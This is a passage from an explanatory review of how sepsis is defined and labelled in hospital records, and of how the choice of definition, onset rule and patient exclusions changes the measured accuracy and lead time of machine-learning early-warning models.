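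| ASE | Counting cases consistently | Blood culture and at least 4 days of new antibiotics | New vasopressor or ventilator, lactate of at least 2.0 mmol/L, a large change in kidney function, bilirubin or platelets |
| SEP-1 | Grading hospitals' treatment | Suspected infection and at least 2 SIRS signs | Organ dysfunction found in the chart |
| Explicit billing codes | Payment | Code for severe sepsis or septic shock | The same code |
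| Implicit billing codes | Research on payment data | Code for an infection | Code for organ dysfunction |
| Chart review | Checking the other methods | Reviewers' judgement | Reviewers' judgement, including whether the infection caused it |

### The same patients under several definitions

*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied five methods of identifying sepsis to 286,759 stays by adult, nonsurgical patients at a hospital in St. Louis. "Sepsis-1" in the table below is the 1991 definition.

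| Definition | Share of stays labelled sepsis | Died in hospital | Also had a sepsis billing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 4.4% | 24.1% | 54.5% |
| SEP-1 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 48.5% |
| Billing codes | 7.2% | 20.4% | – |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 18.8% | 40.1% |
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 13.6% | 37.4% |

Sepsis-3 and ASE each labelled many stays that the other did not. Sepsis-3 labelled 21,550 stays and ASE labelled 12,494, but only 7,763 met both definitions, or 36% of the Sepsis-3 cases and 62% of the ASE cases. Of all the stays that met at least one definition, 30% met both.

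A patient can qualify under Sepsis-3 alone, for instance by receiving antibiotics for only two days. The 4,731 stays that qualified under ASE alone are more surprising, since ASE is meant to be the stricter definition. However, a patient can meet ASE's organ criteria through changes that don't raise the SOFA score. If creatinine doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 mg/dL, ASE counts it as kidney injury, but SOFA gives no points below 1.2. A raised lactate also meets ASE's organ criteria but adds nothing to the SOFA score.

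Researchers applied Sepsis-3 and five other methods to 11,791 ICU admissions from 2008 to 2012 in MIMIC-III, the Boston records for which Johnson published labelling code. Sepsis-3 labelled 49.1% of the admissions as septic, the CDC's criteria 31.9%, the Angus method 28.6% and explicit sepsis codes 9.0%. The researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently several methods classify the same cases, and got values between 0.40 and 0.62. They called this acceptable, although a common rule of thumb sets the minimum at 0.7.

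In Boston, as in St. Louis, mortality was generally higher in the smaller groups. Of the patients with explicit codes, 30.1% died in hospital, compared with 14.5% of those who met Sepsis-3. A definition can have a high death rate because it finds only the sickest patients, so a high rate does not necessarily mean the definition is more accurate. The percentages imply about 840 deaths in the Sepsis-3 group and about 320 in the group with explicit codes. If most of those deaths were due to sepsis, explicit codes missed many sepsis cases.

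*A comparative analysis of sepsis digital phenotyping methods* (2021) found that Sepsis-3 and billing codes disagreed considerably about which of more than 22,000 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV had sepsis. The choice of label also affected how well the models scored.

Ignoring organ dysfunction that another illness already explains can improve a label. For example, a high creatinine level is weak evidence of infection in somebody whose kidneys failed years ago. Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping*, adapted ASE to account for such conditions and tested the adapted version on 233,252 emergency and inpatient visits to three hospitals in Maryland. Physicians reviewed cases it had identified and confirmed 79% of them as sepsis.

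The team compared the methods across all the visits, using billing codes as the reference. When the new method, SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 each found about 91% of the patients with sepsis codes, 32% of the patients labelled by the new method had such a code, compared with 12% for SEP-1 and 7% for Sepsis-3. For ASE the share was 29%, but it found only 75% of the coded patients.

The new method evidently labels fewer people without a sepsis code. It is harder to say how many of those people really had no sepsis, because the codes miss so many cases. Physicians confirmed 79% of the new method's cases, but only 32% had a sepsis code, so the low figures for SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 are probably too low as well. The comparison also covers emergency departments and ordinary wards, and it may be much harder in an ICU to tell which illness is causing an organ to fail.

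### An overlap close to chance

In the Boston data, doctors suspected an infection in 59.9% of admissions, and 75.2% had a total SOFA score of at least 2. If the two were unrelated, 45.0% of admissions (0.599 × 0.752) would have had both. The actual figure was 49.1%, only about four percentage points higher.

| | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected infection and SOFA of at least 2 | 49.1% | 45.0% |
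| Suspected infection only | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| SOFA of at least 2 only | 26.1% | 30.2% |
| Neither | 14.0% | 9.9% |

Among patients with a suspected infection, 82% had a SOFA score of at least 2 (49.1 out of 59.9). Among those without a suspected infection, 65% did (26.1 out of 40.1). If nobody in this second group had sepsis, the SOFA threshold alone would correctly rule it out in about 35% of them, which is its specificity in that group.

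If a doctor takes a culture and starts antibiotics as a precaution for a patient like these who turns out to have no infection, there is roughly a two in three chance that the patient already has enough SOFA points for a sepsis label. The label's specificity in an ICU therefore depends almost entirely on how accurately cultures and antibiotics identify infection.

The calculation shows that organ dysfunction does little to separate septic patients from other ICU patients, but it doesn't show that 45 of every 49 labels are false. Patients are admitted to intensive care because they are seriously ill, and this distorts the comparison. In an ICU that admitted only people with organ failure, half because of an infection and half because of heart attacks or injuries, everyone would have a high SOFA score. The overlap would be exactly what we'd expect by chance, even though infection caused the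 organ failure in every infected patient. Somebody has to read the charts to find out how many of the labelled patients were actually infected.

The calculation also uses the total SOFA score. Requiring a rise in the score would exclude more people, but how many more depends heavily on how the rise is defined. *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients* (Verboom, Frencken and colleagues, 2019) examined suspected infections in two Dutch ICUs, including 501 that began more than two days after admission. In this later group, 99% of patients met the organ criterion if it required a total of at least 2 points at any time in a four-day window. If it required a rise of 2 points within that window, 52% met it, and with a two-day window, 22% did.

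### How many labelled patients had an infection?

In *Determining the Electronic Signature of Infection in Electronic Health Record Data*, Churpek and colleagues (2021) tested the infection part of the definitions at six Illinois hospitals. They reviewed the charts of 2,874 patients whose records contained some hint of infection and added 2,341 patients with no such hint, whom they assumed to be uninfected.

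| Criteria for infection | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (culture and antibiotics) | 81% | 89% |
| Angus (billing codes) | 77% | 90% |
| Rhee (blood culture and sustained antibiotics, as in ASE) | 52% | 97% |

Sepsis-3 identified infection in 30.4% of patients, close to the reviewers' figure of 27.5%. The match is partly luck, because the infections it missed were offset by false positives. At these rates, about 74% of the patients Sepsis-3 counted as infected actually were. The figure would be about 87% for the Rhee criteria, but they missed nearly half of the infections. Specificity is probably lower in intensive care, where uninfected patients are more likely to receive antibiotics and have cultures taken.

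The largest recent check in intensive care is *Sepsis mimics among presumed sepsis patients at intensive care admission* (Lengquist, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2024), which covered 2,664 patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria on arrival at four Swedish ICUs. The team accepted a relevant positive culture as proof of infection and reviewed the records of the 1,122 patients without one. They judged that 656 of these, 25% of the whole group, probably had no infection. Many of these "sepsis mimics" had heart failure, cardiac arrest or respiratory failure of unclear cause.

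To illustrate the problem, the team combined details from several patients into fictional cases. In one, a 78-year-old woman arrives with abdominal pain, low blood pressure and a low body temperature. Her doctors suspect sepsis from an abdominal infection and give her antibiotics, fluids and norepinephrine. Scans then show fluid in her lungs and a swollen liver, and an ultrasound shows severe failure of both sides of her heart. She dies in the ICU. The record-based rule counts her as a sepsis patient throughout.

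The 25% figure depends on how sure the reviewers had to be that a patient had an infection. It fell to 14% when the team accepted a possible infection and rose to 29% when they required a proven one. Limiting the group to patients with at least four days of antibiotics, as ASE does, reduced it only to 20%. The reviewers' criteria also missed some cases, since a clinical review concluded that 6% of the mimics did have sepsis.

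Klein Klouwenberg, Cremer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an older definition in *Likelihood of infection in patients with presumed sepsis* (2015). They followed 2,579 patients whom doctors had treated for sepsis on admission to two Dutch ICUs. Trained observers discussed the cases with senior doctors every day, then reviewed each record after the patient left the ICU or died. They found no infection in 13% of the patients, a possible one in 30%, a probable one in 25% and a definite one in 33%. The team describes the first two groups, 43% of the total, as unlikely to have been infected. That description seems too strong for patients with a possible infection, many of whom may well have had one. Even among patients in shock, however, 34% had no infection or only a possible one.

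The results are worse for infections that begin in the ICU, which matter most to an early-warning model because it cannot predict sepsis that a patient already has on arrival. Verboom and colleagues used data from the same Dutch research project, which rated how likely each suspected infection was. Of the 976 patients who met Sepsis-3 on admission, 59% had a probable or definite infection. Of the 260 who met it later in their stay, only 28% did, while 40% had a possible infection and 32% had none.

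Those 260 patients met a fairly careful version of the rule, for which the researchers reconstructed each patient's baseline from earlier records. Their doctors had also started antibiotics to treat a suspected infection, rather than to prevent one. A program that cannot distinguish treatment from prevention might do worse. The patients came from two university hospitals in one country between 2011 and 2015, so the share may be quite different elsewhere.

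Verboom and colleagues also compared Sepsis-3 with the assessments of researchers who attended daily rounds and applied the older criteria, which combined SIRS signs with organ failure. For patients with a suspected infection on admission, the two methods agreed in 64% of cases. Sepsis-3 labelled 90% of these patients as having sepsis and the older criteria 60%, so 58% agreement would be expected by chance. For later infections, the methods agreed in 58% of cases, against about 50% expected by chance. The comparison was not intended to test which definition was right, but it does show that changing the criteria greatly changes which patients are labelled as having sepsis.

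Other studies report better agreement with chart review. Rhee and colleagues had physicians review 510 hospital records and apply Sepsis-3 themselves, without knowing how the computer or the coders had classified the patients. The criteria that became ASE found 70% of the cases the physicians identified (plausible range 53% to 92%), and 70% of the patients labelled by the criteria had sepsis. Explicit billing codes found only 32% of the cases, although 75% of their labels were correct. None of the 13 patients missed by the ASE criteria died, and most had low oxygen but did not need a ventilator.

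Most of the 57 false alarms were patients whose infection the reviewers later ruled out, or who had a raised lactate level but too few SOFA points. When the team accepted any infection the treating doctors had suspected, and used ASE's own organ thresholds, the share of correct labels rose from 70% to 88%. *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance* reports that a Swedish program that applies Sepsis-3 to hospital records also achieved 88%, with a sensitivity of 89% overall and 79% for sepsis that began in hospital. A label's published accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the reviewers required an infection or only a doctor's suspicion of one, and how many of the patients were in intensive care.

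### Do doctors agree with one another?

Chart review would settle the question if doctors reading the same record agreed. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, sent five written cases to American physicians, most of them intensive care specialists, and 94 completed the survey. Each case described the patient's whole hospital course, so the physicians did not have to guess the outcome. They classified each case as SIRS, sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock or none of these.

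The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The overall kappa was 0.29, which the team classed as poor. One case was a deliberately obvious example of septic shock, with bacteria in the blood and several failing organs, and 96% of the physicians recognised it. Without that case, kappa was 0.11. Physicians who felt strongly confident applying the definitions agreed no better than the rest.

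Another case described a patient with a history of heart failure who developed suspected pneumonia, shock and respiratory failure. About 34% of the physicians diagnosed septic shock and 30% chose "none of the above". Those who rejected severe sepsis mostly doubted that the patient had an infection. In the remaining cases, physicians more often disagreed about whether the organs were failing badly enough, or whether the infection was the cause. Only one written explanation showed a misunderstanding of the definition. A clearer rule might settle how much organ dysfunction is enough, but physicians would still disagree about its cause.

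The survey probably exaggerates the disagreement in everyday practice. The team made four of the five cases ambiguous on purpose, offered five answers and used definitions that Sepsis-3 was just replacing. Only 17% of the physicians they contacted completed the survey. But agreement was still low (kappa 0.18) when the team reduced the answers to sepsis of any kind or no sepsis.

Doctors agreed more often about real patients. In *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*, Lopansri, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied 249 patients with at least two SIRS signs in ICUs at seven American hospitals. The attending physician made a first assessment within 24 hours. Researchers at the hospital made their own and reviewed the case again at discharge, and three outside experts then gave a final verdict. All of them could choose sepsis, inflammation without infection,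 or indeterminate.

The attending physicians and the experts agreed moderately (kappa 0.53), and the experts reclassified 28% of the patients. The experts agreed more closely with the hospital researchers' discharge reviews (kappa 0.76), but they had seen those reviews before they decided. When the team required the discharge review and all three experts to agree, 28% of the patients were classed as having sepsis, 43% as having inflammation without infection, and 30% as indeterminate. Of the patients whom everyone considered uninfected, 57% had received antibiotics in the ICU.

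The team found that early and later diagnoses agreed much less for lung infections than for infections elsewhere, with scores of 0.24 and 0.70 on a version of kappa suited to small groups. Lung infections are hard to diagnose because fluid from a failing heart can look much like pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and bacteria often live in the airways of ventilated patients without causing disease. This is a serious problem for ICU labels, because the lungs were the suspected source in 59% of the patients who met Sepsis-3 during their stay in the Dutch ICUs.

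*Retrospective identification of infection in the emergency department* gives a rough idea of how reliable a single reviewer is. Two physicians independently judged from the same records whether patients had an infection, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.58. The kappa between the physicians' judgement and what the treating doctors had done was 0.50, so a label based on treatment agreed with a reviewer almost as well as a second reviewer did. No label can be expected to match chart review perfectly, and some of the errors that a single reviewer finds may be the reviewer's own.

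### The defence of Sepsis-3

Supporters of Sepsis-3 can reply that much of this criticism tests it for a purpose it was never meant to serve. Seymour and colleagues judged the criteria by how well they predicted death or a long stay in intensive care, and the result for death has been replicated elsewhere. In the Boston data, SOFA predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.74, the same as in the original study. The definition also suits the bedside, where doctors must act before they are certain. A patient with failing organs and a suspected infection needs urgent attention even if the infection later proves doubtful.

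This is a good defence of Sepsis-3 as a guide to risk. It is weaker when researchers use the same criteria to label patients for a model presented as predicting sepsis, because patients without an infection die about as often as patients with one. Lengquist and colleagues found similar crude mortality among mimics and confirmed cases. In the study by Klein Klouwenberg and colleagues, 21% of patients with no infection died, compared with 20% of those with a definite infection. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, patients with no infection or only a possible one had a somewhat higher risk of death than the others.

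A definition can therefore predict death well while including many people who do not have sepsis, and testing it against mortality will not reveal the mistake. The mistake matters once a model's alerts influence treatment. An early alert for a patient like the woman with heart failure might still help by bringing a doctor to her sooner. But a sepsis alert may also lead the doctor to give antibiotics and large amounts of fluid, and extra fluid can make heart failure worse.

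## When does sepsis begin?

Researchers can use Sepsis-3 to identify which patients had sepsis, but not when it began. Seymour and colleagues dated only the suspicion of infection, because they were testing how well a score predicted death and did not need an onset time. Developers of early-warning models do need one, because an alert is early only if it comes before onset. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) reviewed 22 ICU studies and noted that the existing definitions were not designed to provide an exact onset time. Developers have therefore written their own rules for dating onset.

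*Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that checking patients only on arrival finds those who enter the ICU with sepsis but misses those who develop it there. So the program has to apply the criteria hour by hour and then mark one hour as the onset.

### Three onset rules

Most studies use one of three rules:

- The organ dysfunction rule takes the time when the SOFA score has risen by at least 2 points.
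- The suspicion rule takes the time of the culture or the antibiotic, whichever came first.
- The earlier-of-two rule takes the organ dysfunction time or the suspicion time, whichever came first.

*Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* uses the organ dysfunction rule, and *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* uses the suspicion rule. The PhysioNet Challenge 2019, an international competition to predict sepsis, used the earlier of the times given by these two rules. Reyna, Josef and colleagues released labelled records for 40,336 patients and described the competition in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (2020). Developers still train models on these labels, for example in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (June 2026).

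In the earlier example, the patient's SOFA score rose from 3 to 5 at hour 10 and doctors started an antibiotic at hour 14. A model's alert at hour 12 would be two hours early under the suspicion rule and two hours late under the other two. Suppose a second patient also receives an antibiotic at hour 14, but the SOFA score doesn't rise until hour 20. An alert at hour 12 would be early under all three rules, by two hours or eight, depending on the rule.

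| Onset rule | First patient: onset | Alert at hour 12 | Second patient: onset | Alert at hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ dysfunction | Hour 10 | 2 hours late | Hour 20 | 8 hours early |
| Suspicion | Hour 14 | 2 hours early | Hour 14 | 2 hours early |
| Earlier of the two | Hour 10 | 2 hours late | Hour 14 | 2 hours early |

With the usual window for the rise in SOFA, sepsis onset under the organ dysfunction rule can be up to two days earlier than under the suspicion rule, or up to a day later.

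Two teams using the organ dysfunction rule can also date the onset of sepsis to different hours, because they measure the rise in score from different baselines. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* compares each score with the one at the start of the window, while *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) compares it with the lowest score of the previous 24 hours. If a patient's score starts at 4, falls to 2 at hour 8, returns to 4 at hour 12 and reaches 6 at hour 18, the onset is hour 18 by the first method and hour 12 by the second.

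Some researchers use other rules. *FedSepsis* takes the latest time window in which the patient meets both criteria as the onset. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), which presents a dataset of injured patients in intensive care, uses the time of the blood culture. If the first patient's antibiotics met that dataset's requirements, the onset would be hour 20, and the alert at hour 12 would come eight hours before it.

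### How much the rule changes a model's score

Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*. They trained three kinds of model under each of the three rules, using the Boston records in MIMIC-III. The first, a type that had won the PhysioNet Challenge, was a set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The second was a neural network that processes a patient's measurements in sequence. The third was a survival model, which estimates how each measurement raises or lowers the rate at which sepsis occurs.

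Every hour, each model estimated the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next six hours. The team trained the models only on data from before onset, so that the models had to predict sepsis rather than reproduce the labelling rule. For the main results, the team looked for a rise in SOFA score between 24 hours before infection was suspected and 12 hours after.

The number of septic admissions ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the onset rule and the width of the window. The rule affected the number because the team excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering the ICU, so a rule that sets onset earlier excludes more patients. Many onsets fall close to this limit. In *UnfoldML* (2022), which also uses MIMIC-III, 88.1% of the labelled onsets came within six hours of ICU admission.

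The table gives the AUROC of each model. The first three rows show the main results, in which each rule had its own group of patients. The last two come from a second analysis, in which the team applied the earlier-of-two rule's exclusions to all patients and then retrained the models.

| Onset rule | Patients | Decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ dysfunction | Own group | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
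| Suspicion | Own group | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Earlier of the two | Own group, also the common group | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Organ dysfunction | Common group | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| Suspicion | Common group | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.795 |

In the main results, changing the rule changed a model's AUROC by up to 0.06, while the best model beat the others by 0.01 to 0.05 under any one rule. The decision trees scored highest and the survival model lowest under every rule. However, the survival model's score under the easiest rule (0.844) was slightly above the decision trees' score under the hardest (0.829). The plausible ranges overlap slightly, but somebody who saw the two figures in separate papers could easily conclude that the survival model was better.

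Much of the gap arose because each rule selected different patients. In the common group, the difference between the suspicion and earlier-of-two rules shrank from 4.0 points to 2.2 for the decision trees, from 6.3 to 1.2 for the neural network and from 6.4 to 1.5 for the survival model. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of rule in this group, and the decision trees under the hardest rule beat both of the other models under the easiest. So the onset rule can matter more than the model, but only when each rule selects its own patients, as happens when separate teams publish separate papers.

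The excluded patients were probably easier to predict. If a patient's SOFA score rises at hour 2 and doctors start antibiotics at hour 9, the suspicion rule sets the onset at hour 9 and keeps the patient in the study. The model then has several hours of data recorded while the patient's organs were already failing. The other two rules set the onset at hour 2 and exclude the patient.

Cohen and colleagues also varied other parts of the label. Widening or narrowing the window for the rise in SOFA changed the number of patients considerably but hardly affected the models' accuracy. Accepting cultures other than blood lowered every score by roughly 1 to 4 points. The study covers one hospital and three models, so these effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The higher AUROC under the suspicion rule does not make that rule more correct. As the team stresses, it means the models were better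 at predicting the time the rule produced, not that they were better at detecting sepsis.

### What "hours of early warning" means

Lead time is counted back from the labelled onset, so it depends on the onset rule as much as on the model. Moor and colleagues cite a neural network that predicted sepsis 17 hours before the first antibiotic and 36 hours before patients met a definition of sepsis. Reporting only the second figure would make the model's lead time seem about twice as long.

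Papers sometimes treat a computed onset as the moment doctors recognised sepsis. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Accurate Prediction of Sepsis* (2018) concludes in its abstract that the model can predict sepsis 4 to 12 hours before "clinical recognition". But Cohen and colleagues list this study among those that use the organ dysfunction rule, which does not record when doctors recognised sepsis. The researchers also chose the 4 to 12 hours in advance as prediction horizons. A model with a 12-hour horizon may still raise its first alert only an hour before onset.

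For the second patient above, an alert at hour 16 counts as four hours of warning under the organ dysfunction rule, even though the doctors had started antibiotics two hours before the alert.

Two papers can report the same warning time but measure it to different events. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* reports a model that predicts sepsis four hours before the physician decides to start antibiotics. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* also reports four hours, but this is the median time from the alert to the labelled onset, which the paper calls the "actual onset". Only the first figure directly measures how far the prediction precedes the decision to treat.

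The PhysioNet Challenge discouraged very early alerts by giving credit only for those between 12 hours before onset and 3 hours after it, with the most credit at 6 hours before. The best hour for an alert therefore depends on the rule used to define onset. For the first patient, it was hour 4 under the Challenge's rule and would have been hour 8 under the suspicion rule.

### Comparing one paper with another

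Readers often can't allow for these differences, because few teams publish enough detail. Of the 21 studies in the review by Moor and colleagues that computed their labels, 19 did not provide the code. The written description may not be enough either. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* repeats the Challenge's rule almost word for word, but describes the onset as "being earlier than" the suspicion and organ dysfunction times, instead of as the earlier of the two. Taken literally, that would place the onset before both events without specifying the hour.

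Two studies in the review applied Sepsis-3 to MIMIC-III and evaluated their models at onset. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* found 1,840 septic patients and reported an AUROC of 0.88. *Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks* found 570 and reported 0.91. The second model may be better, but the difference of 0.03 is well within the range Cohen and colleagues produced by changing the onset rule, which also changed which patients were included. Moor and colleagues judged the studies too different to combine in a meta-analysis.

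### Which rule for which purpose?

Cohen and colleagues consider the organ dysfunction rule the most clinically meaningful for past records, because sepsis is by definition organ dysfunction caused by infection. The rule is sensible for a model meant to warn that an infected patient is about to deteriorate, but less suitable for showing that a model would speed up treatment, since doctors may have started treatment before organ dysfunction began.

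For that purpose the suspicion rule is better, because it dates the onset to a doctor's action. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, a study of a model in hospital use, similarly measures from 15 minutes before the first culture or antimicrobial order. However, this makes a model look better when doctors act late. If the first patient's antibiotic had come at hour 18 instead of hour 14, the lead time of the alert at hour 12 would have grown from two hours to six, with no change in the model or the patient's condition.

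The strictest rule dates onset from whichever comes first, the patient's deterioration or the doctors' response, so an alert counts as early only if it comes before both. But onset then marks organ failure in some patients and a doctor's decision in others, which makes an average lead time hard to interpret.

Long before machine learning, researchers who study treatment had a similar dispute over when to start timing care to judge whether it was prompt. *Reducing mortality in severe sepsis*, a study of Portuguese ICUs, measured from the patient's arrival at the hospital. Others measured from diagnosis, or from when blood pressure fell or lactate rose. The Portuguese team argued that measuring from diagnosis could falsely reassure doctors, since a hospital that takes six hours to recognise sepsis can still appear to treat it quickly. The 2018 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidance measured from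 triage for patients who arrived through the emergency department, but *Challenging the One-hour Sepsis Bundle* objects that up to 53% of patients show no sign of severe sepsis or septic shock at that point.

### Is there a single moment of onset?

Sepsis usually has no clear starting moment like the blocking of an artery in a heart attack. An infection spreads, the body's response to it changes, and organs deteriorate at different speeds. Singer and colleagues describe sepsis as a syndrome whose characteristics "evolve over time". The rise of 2 SOFA points is a convention for separating sepsis from milder illness, and the hour when a patient reaches that threshold need not coincide with any particular change in the body.

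Infrequent measurements make the onset time even less certain. Singer and colleagues warn that SOFA may not promptly capture organ dysfunction, because several of its components require laboratory tests. In the Challenge data, hospitals updated most laboratory values about once a day. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL at six in the morning and 2.1 mg/dL at six the next morning. The kidney score has risen by 2 points, and a program will date the onset to the second test, although creatinine could have crossed the threshold at any time between the two. An alert at midnight would count as six hours early even if creatinine had crossed the threshold the previous afternoon.

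People who read the charts do not agree on when sepsis begins either. *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018) tested agreement on time zero under SEP-1, the Medicare measure. SEP-1 normally sets time zero when the last of three elements appears in the record: a suspected infection, two SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, all within six hours. At each of three American hospitals, the official reviewer and two clinicians independently applied this rule, to 80 cases in all. All three reviewers agreed to within a minute in 29 cases (36%) and to within three hours in 54 (67.5%). Agreement was worst when sepsis began after admission, as it does for the patients an ICU model is meant to help. The reviewers gave the same time in only 4 of those 25 cases.

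Part of this disagreement comes from searching the notes for the first mention of an infection. A program that looks for cultures and antibiotics avoids that search and gives the same hour every time it runs, but that hour may still be wrong. A difference of an hour or two between two models' lead times is therefore weak evidence that one warns earlier, even if both use the same rule.

Developers still need a reference time for training and testing, but they can use more than one. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to estimate two onset times for each patient from published case reports. One is based on SOFA and the other on qSOFA, a quick bedside score for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. ICU researchers could likewise report lead times relative to both organ dysfunction and the first treatment, which would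 be more informative than either figure alone. For the first patient, the alert at hour 12 would then be two hours after the organs began to fail and two hours before the doctors responded.

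## Which patients are left out?

Researchers rarely use every patient in a database. *SepsisLens* (Ou and Li, 2026) kept 46,676 ICU admissions from MIMIC-III for its warning model, while Shao and colleagues kept 1,634 patients from the same database. Exclusions are usually sensible, but they change which patients the accuracy figures describe. Cohen and colleagues found that changing the group of patients can alter a model's score even when the onset rule stays the same.

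### Sepsis that has already begun

Developers usually exclude patients whose labelled onset comes before ICU admission or soon after it, because a warning would come too late. The cutoff varies. *DeepAISE* (2019), which describes a model built on patients from Emory in Atlanta, excludes onsets in the first 4 hours. So does *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a study of eight ICUs in Berlin. Shao and colleagues exclude onsets in the first 24 hours, because their model needs a full day of measurements to make a prediction.

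Excluding early cases can remove most of the sepsis in an ICU, as the early onsets in the *UnfoldML* data suggest. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a dataset for studying the course of sepsis rather than predicting it, contains 35,239 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) counts about 65,000 patients in that database, so roughly half had sepsis by this measure. In the Emory cohort, only 1,445 of 25,820 patients (5.6%) did. The hospitals and labelling rules differ, but the exclusion of early cases probably explains much of the gap.

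The remaining cases also differ in cause, because sepsis that begins in an ICU often comes from a ventilator or a catheter rather than from the illness that brought the patient in. Verboom and colleagues found in the Dutch ICUs that the labels for these cases are also less reliable, so excluding early sepsis removes the better-labelled cases.

The exclusion also doesn't guarantee that the remaining patients were free of sepsis at the start, because it relies on the label. The patients Shao and colleagues counted as developing sepsis after the first day already had a median SOFA score of 11, against 6 for the others, and clearly higher lactate. Some of them may have had sepsis from the beginning but been labelled late because their doctors were slow to take a culture. For those patients, the model would be detecting an existing illness.

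Studies that predict sepsis outcomes often exclude patients who develop sepsis later in their ICU stay. *A Knowledge Distillation Approach for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2023), for example, excludes patients if doctors first suspected infection more than 24 hours after ICU admission. This and its other selection rules leave 7,663 patients from MIMIC-IV. A study that instead excludes patients who have sepsis early in their stay can cover almost entirely different kinds of patient.

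### Antibiotics and surgery

Some teams also exclude patients who have already received antibiotics. *DeepAISE* uses intravenous antibiotics and cultures from before ICU admission to identify patients who arrived with sepsis. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* excludes anyone who had a culture taken or received an antibiotic in the 48 hours before the prediction, to focus on the patients most likely to benefit.

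Doctors already suspect an infection in most patients who start antibiotics before intensive care, so an alert about infection would add little. But they may not know whether the infection will turn into sepsis. Someone with a kidney infection might start antibiotics on a ward, get worse and move to intensive care. A model tested without such patients may do badly on them. Excluding everyone who had earlier antibiotics also removes people who received them only as a precaution before an operation.

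Surgery is another common reason for exclusion, because a labelling program can misclassify patients recovering from an operation as septic. The ward study excludes patients who had surgery in the previous 72 hours, to avoid confusing post-surgical care with sepsis care. *Early Prediction of Mortality in Critical Care Setting in Sepsis Patients* (2021) excludes patients with previous cardiac surgery.

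Inferring infection from antibiotics alone can greatly change which patients are labelled as having a suspected infection. In *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021) combined five databases and used this method for the two that had few or no culture records, counting repeated antibiotics as a sign of suspected infection. They compared it with a method that also used cultures in the Amsterdam database, where most patients were surgical. Only 42% of the suspected infections found by either method were found by both, although the figure was 78% among non-surgical patients.

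Excluding surgical patients gives cleaner labels but leaves a model untested on people who develop infections after operations. It can also change the model's measured accuracy. Moor and colleagues traced their model's higher accuracy in the Amsterdam database to the surgical patients, but did not find the same pattern in the other databases.

### Short, long and repeat stays

A model needs some data, so researchers leave out patients who stayed less than a minimum time. Moor and colleagues require at least 6 hours, *DeepAISE* 8 and Shao and colleagues 48. *SurvBench* (2025), a program for preparing ICU data, requires 24 hours because shorter stays are often transfers or administrative artefacts.

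A short stay can also end in death. Suppose a patient enters the ICU at noon on Monday, goes into septic shock that evening and dies at ten on Tuesday night. The stay lasted 34 hours, so a study that requires at least 48 would exclude this patient, for whom a warning might have mattered a great deal. Counting only people who lived long enough to enter a study is a form of survivorship bias. To avoid this, *External validation of the CALLY index and development of a laboratory-based model*, a study that predicts deaths from sepsis, kept patients who died within 48 hours.

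*DeepAISE* excludes stays of more than 20 days. Moor and colleagues exclude patients whose sepsis began after the seventh day, whereas the Berlin team keeps long stays but uses only the first seven days of each. If a patient develops sepsis on day 9, the Berlin method keeps a week of data from before the illness, and Moor and colleagues' method excludes the patient. Neither method tests whether a model can predict late infections, which long-stay patients are especially at risk of getting.

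Repeat ICU stays cause a statistical problem because stays by the same person are not independent. *Clinically Interpretable Sepsis Early Warning via LLM-Guided Simulation of Temporal Physiological Dynamics* (2026) keeps only hospital admissions with a single ICU stay. This excludes patients who improved, went to a ward and then returned to the ICU, and a new infection is one plausible reason for returning. It also doesn't fully remove the dependence, since the same person can be admitted to hospital more than once. The study's 55,452 ICU admissions came from 42,372 patients.

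*Early Prediction of Mortality in Critical Care Setting in Sepsis Patients* uses only each patient's first ICU stay, so its model is untested on readmissions. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* keeps every stay because some databases don't show which stays belong to the same patient. The same person may therefore appear in both the training and test data.

### Missing data and old records

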